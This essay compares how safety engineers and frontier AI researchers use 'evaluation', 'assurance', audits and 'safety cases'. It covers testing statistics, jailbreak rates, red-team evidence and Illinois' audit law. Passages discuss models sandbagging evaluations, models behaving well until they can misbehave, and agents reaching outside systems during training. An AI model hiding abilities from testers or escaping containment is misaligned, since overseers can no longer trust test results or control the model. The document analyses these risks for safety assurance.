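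In computer security, "evaluation" has a third meaning. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, a licensed laboratory examines a product against a document that sets out what the product must protect. The evaluation is the laboratory's whole judgment. It includes an *evaluation assurance level* from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure.

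A developer who says "we evaluated the model for biological risk" could therefore mean that researchers gave it biology problems, that someone compared the risk with a limit, or that an independent laboratory checked the model against a standard. The developer can avoid the misunderstanding by describing the work instead. A listener who then objects that nobody compared the risk with anything is criticizing the work rather than the wording.

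### Verification and validation

Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which establishes that a system meeting its specification would do what people need. A pump that never exceeds its specified maximum rate passes verification. But if that rate is harmless to an adult and lethal to a newborn, and the ward treats newborns, validation should have caught the mistake.

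Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. This is close to the engineers' meaning, except that engineers check a system against its specification. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect the *validity* of evals, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, under conditions that resemble real use. Validating a test is different from validating a system's requirements, because a test can accurately measure one ability when the danger comes from something else.

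OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test. An auditor could verify that figure by repeating the test, but validating the safeguard would require showing that refusing this share of requests protects people from the attackers they actually face.

### Four things called assurance

ISO/IEC 15026, the standard on assurance for systems and software, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds, so anyone offering assurance must state the claim. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance helps developers make a system safe, gives outside assessors a basis for approving it, and shows users why and under what conditions they can trust it.

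The British government uses "AI assurance" more broadly, to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Bias audits and certificates of good management can count as assurance, even without a structured argument about harm. Zhao uses a similar definition, which includes testing, auditing, certification and governance, and notes that China's national standard for AI vocabulary contains no established translation of the term.

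In 2018, researchers at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. By assurance they meant the ability to monitor and control a system while it runs, for example by inspecting its reasoning or switching it off. A safety engineer would call an off switch a safeguard and use "assurance" for the evidence that it works. A company that installs an off switch has therefore added assurance in DeepMind's sense, but an engineer would still need evidence that the switch works.

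Accountants use "assurance" in a fourth sense. An auditor gives "limited" or "reasonable" assurance depending on how much checking supports the opinion. Brundage and colleagues use this distinction as a starting point for their own scale of AI audits.

### How safe, and how confident

Bloomfield and Rushby say an assurance case should deliver two judgments: how safe the system is (for example, that it will fail less than once in a billion hours) and how confident anyone can be in that figure. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in 20. Engineers reach the first judgment by analysing reliability, but rely largely on expert opinion for the second.

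The second judgment can matter far more than the first. In an invented example, an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails once in a billion hours, but thinks that if this is wrong, the true rate is probably about once in 100,000 hours. The rate to expect is then

0.95 × 0.000000001 + 0.05 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0000005

or about one failure in 2 million hours. That is 500 times worse than the headline figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Redesigning the system to fail once in 10 billion hours would barely change the result. Raising the assessor's confidence to 99% would cut the expected rate to a fifth.

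Such doubt is reasonable. Strigini's 2025 talk to other specialists in reliable computing, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, started from the premise that costly analyses claiming accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong". Bloomfield and Rushby add that the confidence people need differs by orders of magnitude between everyday products and those that could do great harm. In their view, engineers need different methods to reach the higher level of confidence, because working harder at the same ones won't get them there.

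"Confidence" also has two meanings. Bloomfield and Rushby's 95% is a degree of belief that should account for everything that could be wrong. A statistician's 95% describes a procedure that gives a wrong answer because of an unlucky sample at most one time in 20. It doesn't account for the possibility of having run the wrong tests.

### What a clean run of tests can show

The 3/*n* limit on what clean trials can show follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is

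(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with *n* trials and no failures is the *p* at which such a run has a 5% chance. When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For instance, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
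|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

A single failure during the run raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a related calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy on a test bench would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the people responsible for the most critical software do not usually supply a rigorous demonstration that it meets such targets. Frontier researchers who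 cannot supply one are therefore in a similar position, although engineers can also draw on their knowledge of the design.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. It also argues that they should do so where they can, because a company that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

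Butler and Finelli expected that the cost of equipment would rarely allow more than ten copies on test. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it can easily produce 3 million answers. But Butler and Finelli also noted that somebody has to decide whether each output is right. If an expert takes a minute over each answer, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Developers can have another model mark the answers. If that model misses a random tenth of the dangerous answers, a slightly longer test makes up for it, but if it fails to recognise one whole type of dangerous answer, no number of trials will reveal the problem.

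Developers also repair a model when they find a weakness and then test it again. Software engineers once hoped to predict high reliability from the falling failure rate over such repairs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. But each remaining bug was harder to find than the last. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend to the reliability that a flight system needs, and calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

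A repaired model is a new model, so trials from before the repair count towards the 3/*n* limit only if the repair made nothing worse. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others. Brundage and colleagues warn that ordinary updates can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

### Why an attacker is not a random trial

Engineers disagree about whether software has a failure rate. Because a flaw always produces the same failure in the same conditions, Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as if failures were random. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but argue that its inputs arrive unpredictably. If only one input in a million triggers a flaw, the program will fail at random moments, about once every million inputs.

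On their account, a failure rate describes a program together with whoever supplies the inputs. This is why testers must choose inputs as often as they would occur in real use, and why the calculation doesn't work for deliberate misuse. Suppose a developer draws 300 ordinary conversations at random, and the model gives dangerous help in none of them. The developer can conclude that the model gives such help in fewer than about 1% of ordinary conversations. But an odd phrase that gets past the filters might come up by chance once in a trillion conversations, and a person who has discovered it will use it every time. The failure rate for that person is close to 100%, even though the model is the same.

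Replacing the ordinary conversations with 300 attacks by a red team doesn't solve the problem. Attackers are not a random sample of a known population, and their attempts are seldom independent. If the team tried five techniques and reworded each 60 times, it may have learned little more than it would from five trials. Five trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The team also can't test techniques that haven't been invented yet.

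A red team's results support two other kinds of claim. If the team succeeds, there is a way past the safeguards, and no statistics are needed to show it. If it fails, the result shows roughly how much effort was not enough. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with events they can't sample, such as tsunamis, so they design for the largest one they consider credible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how security specialists do the same with a *design basis threat*, a specified attacker that the system must withstand. An AI developer could report that four skilled people with a month and full knowledge of the filters failed to get working instructions. That is more informative than a refusal rate, because a critic can argue that real attackers would have six months. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it may be difficult to list enough such threats for AI.

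### One in a million and 8.5%

McDermid and colleagues compare the engineers' target of one dangerous failure in a million hours with jailbreaks that succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. The published rates for 2026 are lower. In OpenAI's test of Astra, 8.5% of requests got through, and Gray Swan reported a 6.2% success rate for a single attack on Gemini 4 Neon. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't show which model is safer. Both rates still appear to be nearly five orders of magnitude above the engineers' target.

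Most of that gap comes from the units. Imagine a service that handles 10 million conversations an hour, each lasting six minutes. One conversation in a million is a deliberate attack, and 8.5% of the attacks succeed. There are then ten attacks an hour, and the same performance looks like this:

| Unit | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Per deliberate attack | 8.5 in 100 |
| Per conversation | About 1 in 12 million |
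| Per hour that one person spends using the service | 0.85 in a million |
| Per hour across the whole service | 0.85 |

This service meets the target of one in a million per hour of use, but across the whole service someone defeats the safeguards almost every hour. An airline passenger reasonably cares about the risk per hour of flight, because they are on the aircraft. The total risk across the service matters more to the victims of a cyberattack or an outbreak, who may never have used the model.

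McDermid and colleagues were therefore right not to reject the frontier rates on this comparison alone, but the difference in units doesn't make those rates acceptable. A successful jailbreak is not itself an injury, and a "dangerous failure" in engineering may not be one either. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of a service's conversations are real attacks, so only the first row of the table is based on a measurement.

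### Evidence that a model can't do something

Frontier researchers can object that failure rates are often irrelevant. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument doesn't need one, because a model that lacks the knowledge to make a pathogen can't explain to anyone how to do it. Similarly, a syringe that holds too little of a drug to hurt a patient doesn't need a million hours of testing.

This reply is good when testers are checking whether a model lacks an ability, because they don't need to imitate ordinary use and should do everything they can to draw the ability out. But OpenAI can no longer use this reply for Astra's cyber abilities, so the case for releasing Astra has to depend on how often the safeguards fail.

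A model's reply also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. Researchers call this work *elicitation*, and it includes better instructions, extra software tools and further training. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to ask whether each piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim. A model's failure on an eval often would, since the result is the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't find it.

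A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that experts think there is a 10% chance that a model can guide a novice. If it can't, the eval certainly finds nothing. If it can, a hurried eval misses the ability half the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5%

The hurried eval has only halved the experts' doubt. An eval that misses the ability one time in 20 would reduce it to about 0.6%. In both cases, the developer would report that testers found no dangerous ability, so readers need to know how likely the testers were to find it if the model had it.

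Some models may recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, which is called *sandbagging*. Brundage and colleagues expect sandbagging to become more likely as models grow more capable. It is harder to deal with than poor elicitation because repeating the eval doesn't help. A model that hides an ability whenever it detects a test will hide it 3 million times in a row. The trials then don't show how the model behaves in use, so both the 3/*n* calculation and the inability claim fail. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging inside the model, or try to make their tests indistinguishable from real work.

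McDermid and colleagues doubt that an argument from inability can be strong unless people can see into the model and understand it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that current evals in general "deliver very low confidence", because there is no accepted theory for using test results to draw conclusions about untested situations. This disagreement would remain even if both sides stopped using the words "evaluation" and "assurance". Developers could help settle it by comparing the abilities that testers found in past models before release with those that users had found a year later. If users rarely found anything important that testers had missed, frontier researchers would have good grounds for relying on their evals.

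### Levels of assurance for an audit

An eval that a company runs on its own model raises a further doubt, about the company. Brundage and colleagues would address it with outside audits, in which independent experts check a developer's claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards, using information that the public can't see. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

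| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with filters on and off, and read some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating a sample of the company's own evals, interviewing staff and looking for sandbagging | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
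| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspect continuously, in several independent teams, with unannounced visits and records that reveal tampering | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already do AAL-1 audits, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

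The levels grade the audit, as the Common Criteria levels do. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. Someone used to safety integrity levels could easily misread the scale, because a higher SIL does mean more dependable protection. Brundage and colleagues also discovered, after writing most of their paper, that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" to mean something very different, and that "AAL" was an established abbreviation in the field of checking users' identities.

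At the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, the auditors and the engineers nearly agree. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit relies heavily on the company's own statements and wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They therefore give a cautious sample conclusion for this level, which Bloomfield and Rushby could accept in full: over three weeks of outside access, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

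At higher assurance levels, the two groups worry about different things. Going from AAL-1 to AAL-4 mostly removes the possibility that the company has made a mistake or lied, but does less to remove the possibility that an honest company doesn't understand its own model. At AAL-3, auditors would study the model's internal workings thoroughly, yet Brundage and colleagues still list unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty. An engineer would probably consider this the largest doubt, and a longer audit will not remove it unless the science improves.

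### The audits that Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first US state law to require independent third parties to audit frontier developers every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and begins on 1 January 2028. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for later ones.

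Lawyers describe the audits differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that auditors will examine a developer's compliance, and Latham & Watkins also describe a compliance audit. DLA Piper (2026) writes of audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". A client who read only the last two might expect an outside laboratory to test each model for dangerous abilities.

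On the compliance reading, auditors would mainly check whether the developer did what the law and its own published framework require. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the law as requiring the framework to cover catastrophic risk, safeguards, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations, among other subjects. But a developer could still set a lenient threshold, comply with it fully and pass. The auditors would have verified the company's conduct without validating the threshold. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that audits need meaningful standards to audit against.

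A compliance audit is still worth having. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier rules that rely on developers' own documents and reports, and an outsider may well discover that a company skipped an eval it had promised to run. If the auditors repeat some of those evals themselves, the work would begin to resemble AAL-2. But if they only confirm that the evals took place, a clean audit would not change the chance that the testers missed a dangerous ability.

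## What a "safety case" argues, and when

An audit can confirm that a company followed its own framework without showing that following it made the model safe. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the developer to use a safety case to show that a model is below the framework's capability thresholds and why a model below them is safe enough to release. Safety engineers expect the same kind of argument and define it in nearly the same words. The two communities disagree more about when the argument should begin and how much of a model's history it should cover.

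### Three definitions, phrase by phrase

The usual engineering definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 safety standard for military systems. As Feakins and colleagues quote it, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a specified use in a specified setting. Buhl and colleagues cite the same standard, but Clymer and colleagues wrote their own definition.

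| | UK defence standard | Clymer and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | A system | The AI models, other software and people that the service needs to work safely | A frontier AI system, with its training, safeguards and access rules |
| The context | A given application in a given operating environment | A deployment setting, for a limited period | An operational context, usually open-ended use by many people |
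| How safe | Safe | Unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Safe enough, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk |
| The harms | Not listed | Catastrophes | Catastrophes, though a case could cover other risks |
| The moment | Not stated | Before deployment, and again if the developer extends the period | Before a major decision, usually deployment |

Clymer and colleagues define the system broadly enough to include the contractors who review flagged outputs, so Dobbe's complaint that AI researchers leave people out of the system doesn't apply to their definition.

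The sentence in the defence standard omits the word "acceptably". Engineers add it because no useful system is free of risk, and Buhl and colleagues' "safe enough" means the same thing. Frontier researchers are less settled on whether to put a number on acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues' sketch had one, but a month later Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) left it out of *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They thought a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve, because nobody could reliably connect eval results to it. Buhl and Schuett worked on both papers.

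The harms differ more. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. A chatbot that regularly gave patients harmful advice could therefore have a sound frontier safety case. Clymer and colleagues also count a catastrophe against an AI system only if it would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. A hospital buying the chatbot would need to know both limits before relying on the phrase "safety case".

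The defence definition doesn't specify when to write the safety case. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers start it at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until the system leaves service. This rule comes from the rest of the standard and from practice, so a researcher could copy the definition accurately without learning the rule.

### The objection from York

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object that frontier safety cases mostly justify a release after development is over. In their reading, the argument is that a system is safe "because it does not do bad things upon deployment". They compare this with an aircraft engine. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but that test is one step in an argument that the aircraft is safe mainly because people made careful decisions throughout its design.

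A through-life case for an AI model would record similar decisions. Before training, managers might consider whether a new architecture would make the model's reasoning harder for people to read. During training, researchers might change the data to limit what the model learns about weapons. The case would also cover tests before release and whatever the developer does afterwards until it withdraws the model.

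Feakins and colleagues also object to making separate safety arguments for different parts of the life cycle. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment but say others could adapt their framework to training decisions. Hilton and colleagues, at AISI, proposed in 2025 that developers might write a separate "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues fear that separate cases would miss how one stage affects another. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because its training data left out dangerous biology, then later give it a tool that searches the web. Engineers also divide up safety cases, and a long one may analyse the whole system and its components separately, so the division itself is less of a problem than the lack of an argument that the parts fit together.

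If these objections are right, they weaken the reason for using safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of safety cases in older industries supports a frontier safety case only if the frontier case uses the same methods.

### A claim that rests on evidence alone

Goemans and colleagues' template sets out an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. It uses a notation called *Claims, Arguments, Evidence*, in which a claim is a statement about the world, evidence is a test result or a document, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. One of Feakins and colleagues' objections is that claim C2.2, that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests on evidence with no argument in between.

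They are right about the claim. Goemans and colleagues support it directly with three items: evidence that the developer is monitoring for new kinds of attack, a policy for revising the safety case if one appears, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. By contrast, they divide the neighbouring claim, about conventional attacks, into particular attackers and targets, replace each of these with tasks that testers can set, and explain at every step why the replacement is fair.

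But evidence can reasonably sit directly under a claim. Every such argument has to reach evidence somewhere, and in Feakins and colleagues' own diagram, evidence also supports the lowest goals directly. C2.2, however, is far too broad for its evidence. Monitoring and an emergency procedure show that the developer is ready to respond to a new attack, not that the model poses no risk of one. To get from the evidence to the claim, someone would have to argue that new attacks develop slowly enough for the developer to notice and stop them before they do unacceptable harm.

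Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that this is false as a *defeater*, a reason the evidence may fail to support the claim, and add that monitoring may not catch harm from open models in time. Another defeater is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They leave both to a fuller safety case. But if they had written out the missing argument, its weakest premise would have become a claim that needed its own evidence.

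A similar gap appears where Goemans and colleagues say that conventional and novel attacks are opposites, so together they must cover every possible attack. But they define conventional attacks as using well-understood, currently observed techniques, and novel attacks as using currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake quickly because the template sets out each claim separately, which is a good reason to write safety cases even when they are incomplete.

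### One argument in both styles

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a model does not materially help a novice attacker. In Goemans and colleagues' template, one such attacker is a "technical non-expert", for instance a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical infrastructure such as a water supply. Help is material if it makes the analyst as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. A short version of the argument might run like this, with invented scores:

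1. Testers can't let anyone attack a real water company, so they use puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.
2. Experts confirm that the puzzles need the same skills as a real attack.
3. Without the model, data analysts solve 10 puzzles in 100 and apprentices solve 35.
4. With the model, data analysts solve 18. The model working with a little human guidance solves 20.
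5. The testers tried the best available instructions, software tools and extra training, and found no sign that the model was hiding its ability.
6. The model therefore doesn't bring a data analyst up to the level of an apprentice.

This argument depends on at least six claims: the puzzles are realistic, the scores without the model are accurate, the tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model, nobody made a mistake in running them, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model didn't hide any of it. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later researchers assign probabilities. If the six claims are independent and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer can be only about 74% sure that all of them hold. If one of them failed, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

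An engineer could keep this argument and put it inside a longer one. Feakins and colleagues organise their own example around controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Applied to the novice attacker, a case of that kind might look like this:

| Stage | What the developer argues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Somebody decided how much the model should learn about breaking into computers, and had good reasons | The decision, the alternatives and the results of filtering the data |
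| During training | The model stayed below an apprentice's level, and staff investigated any sudden improvement | Dated test results and a record of what staff did about them |
| Release | The model doesn't bring a data analyst up to an apprentice's level | The six-step argument |
| In use | Staff would notice if novices began to succeed, and could stop them in time | Monitoring results, practice shutdowns and the name of the person who can order one |
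| Withdrawal | Old copies don't stay in use without safeguards | A list of the copies and who holds them |

The longer version explains why the model is weak. If the developer kept detailed attack methods out of the training data, the weakness is partly deliberate, and a reviewer can ask whether the next model will have the same limits. If nobody knows why the model scored badly, a small change in training could remove the weakness without warning.

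The training record is also evidence that doesn't depend on the puzzles. A model that hides its ability from testers can't alter the record of what its developers trained it on. In an earlier example, a hurried eval lowered the estimated chance that a model had a dangerous ability from 10% to about 5%. If experts had already concluded from the training record that the chance was 2%, the same eval would lower it to about 1%.

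A hazard analysis at the start might also raise doubts about the choice of attacker. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, because a model that can't enable those is unlikely to be of high concern in other scenarios. But a model that doesn't help a data analyst, who may not know what to ask, could still save a skilled attacker weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues partly recognise this when they call for research into how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent, as well as more skilled.

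### How much history a case needs

Frontier researchers have also considered safety cases during development. Buhl and colleagues mention that people in some industries write a safety case before building the system and update it throughout its life. They suggest that a developer's own staff could use one in the same way to decide what safeguards a model needs, and that managers could consult one before starting a training run. The safety case they sketch also expires. It allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

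Feakins and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They credit Buhl and colleagues with a brief discussion of through-life steps, and Hilton and colleagues with practical steps during development, but object that neither says enough. They also read Hilton and colleagues as treating arguments about a company's organisation and training culture as relevant only to systems with limited abilities, and believe instead that these matter more as a system becomes more capable.

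A better reply is that an inability argument may not need much evidence about how the model was developed. If a model can't help a novice even after testers have trained it to try, it hardly matters whether the developers were careful or lucky. It is also harder to predict how an AI model will behave from its design than how an engine will. An engineer can calculate the load a turbine blade will bear from its shape and material, but nobody can work out what a model will do from a list of training decisions, so even a through-life case for a model would depend heavily on tests at the end.

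That reply becomes weaker as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from arguments about inability to arguments about control, and then to *trustworthiness arguments*, which claim that a model capable of serious harm will consistently avoid causing it. The developer must then consider whether the model behaves well only until it finds a good opportunity to misbehave. Good behaviour in tests can't settle this, because a model waiting for such an opportunity would behave well too, so it matters a great deal how the developers trained the model. Hilton and colleagues ask how far current training encourages deception, and Feakins and colleagues consider this just the sort of question a safety case should address.

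The York objection therefore only moderately weakens an inability argument such as Goemans and colleagues' template, but it is much more serious for a developer whose model is capable enough to be dangerous. If that developer kept no record of its training decisions, it would lack evidence that it could not easily recreate.

### Paper safety

Engineers know that a long and careful-looking safety case can be worthless. Feakins and colleagues use the term *paper safety* for a case that merely confirms what its writers already believed, so approving it becomes a bureaucratic exercise. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Tim Kelly, who developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, criticised "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that nobody consults once they are finished.

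Military aviation was already familiar with the method, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Kelly's notation. Starting early and using the right diagrams therefore can't be enough, because people can fill in a document kept throughout a system's life as mechanically as one written the week before release. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write well or review effectively.

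Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a related objection to frontier safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks these cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Such effects could arise because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the narrow version they also reject.

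Their answer describes how people should use the method, but Greenblatt worries about what companies will do under commercial pressure. Goemans and colleagues share some of that worry, warning that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly. There is also reason to doubt that a company could produce a high-assurance case for a dangerous model even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably, and Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that a case covering every risk across a frontier model's life was not feasible.

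Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. This is a sensible defence against paper safety, but it works only if they can reject the case. When the company that wrote the case also reviews it, the same commercial pressure affects both jobs.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases much earlier, after its agents had reached outside systems during tests and training. Its initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as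 rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the procedure in more detail. The documentation covers how the developers train the model to behave, contain it, and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run. Auditors are to have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

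By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to others, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure the September proposal would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today".

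The proposal addresses much of the York critique. It requires an argument while the developers can still change the model, and it makes that argument a condition of continuing. A mandatory dissent is also a good remedy for paper safety, because it gives someone the job of finding what the authors would prefer not to see.

One part of the defence definition, "a given application in a given operating environment", fits a training run much more closely than a worldwide release. Developers can't describe every setting in which the public will use a general-purpose model, but they can describe a training run, because they choose the computers, the network connections, the tasks and the staff who watch the alerts.

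But a safety case for training can mean an argument that nobody will come to harm during the run, for example because the model can't reach the internet, or an argument that the run will produce a model that is safe to use later. OpenAI's rules on containment and monitoring mainly support the first argument. Its checks on training data and scoring also support the second, because a model that learns to cheat for a high score may go on cheating after release. Feakins and colleagues mostly want the second argument, and good containment is little evidence for it.

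The proposed cases also begin too late to be fully through-life. Developers normally use reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. By then they have already chosen the architecture and most of the data, including any data about weapons. And if OpenAI writes a new argument for each of its three stages, it could reproduce the division that Feakins and colleagues criticise. OpenAI could avoid this by carrying one case from stage to stage and updating the earlier parts when later evidence contradicts them.

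### Two documents without the name

Suppose an engineer and a developer agree not to say "safety case", "assurance case" or "safety argument". The engineer asks for a dated record of every decision that affected how dangerous the model could be, with the reasons, from the choice of training data to the model's withdrawal. The developer offers an argument, written before release, that the model can't help a novice attack a water company. They can easily agree that these are different documents and that both are useful. A new name for the developer's document would also remove part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, since they suggest that AI researchers who only want to present evidence at deployment should use a different term.

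The engineer and the developer may still disagree about whether the record would help anyone predict what the model will do. Researchers could test this by giving one group of reviewers a model's test results and another group both the results and the model's training history. A year later, they could check which group had better predicted the problems users found. If the second group did no better, it would be hard to justify compiling a full history for that kind of model.

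They may also disagree about what the company should do when it can't write a convincing argument. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so the company would have to withhold the model. A rule that required only an honest account of the evidence would let the company release the model if it told the public how dangerous it might be.

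## Misunderstandings in standards work, consultations and critiques

Definitions matter most in European standards work, where the meaning of a word can decide whether a company has met its legal duties. Standards committees meet in private, so outsiders have to reconstruct the committees' arguments from drafts, official papers and interviews with members. Most of the evidence for the other cases, which involve the EU's code of practice, a British defence standard and a planned industry body, comes from one side of an argument or from unnamed sources.

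### Whose risk a standard should cover

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

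CEN and CENELEC can save time by adopting international standards from ISO and the IEC. Soon after the Act entered into force in August 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* why this wouldn't work for risk management. The existing international work tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. That work resembles ISO 31000, which ties risk to an organisation's objectives, while the Act's definition of risk follows Guide 51's. ISO publishes both documents, so nobody can settle the matter by appealing to "the international definition of risk". The dispute was between two traditions of writing standards, and neither side was a frontier developer.

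Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year because of their age. Five sue and win €20,000 each, so the fault costs the company €100,000 a year, while fixing it would cost €500,000 a year. A manager who measures risk by the company's finances would not fix the software. Under the Act's definition, the risk is to the applicants, and it doesn't depend on how many sue.

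The ISO 31000 definition would cover the applicants if the company chose to make fair treatment one of its objectives, but the Act doesn't leave that choice to the company. If both sides stopped saying "risk", they could agree that the fault does little harm to the company and a great deal to the applicants. They would still have to decide which harm a standard should make the company reduce. Parliament and governments had already decided this when they passed the Act, which makes JRC's objection hard to reject.

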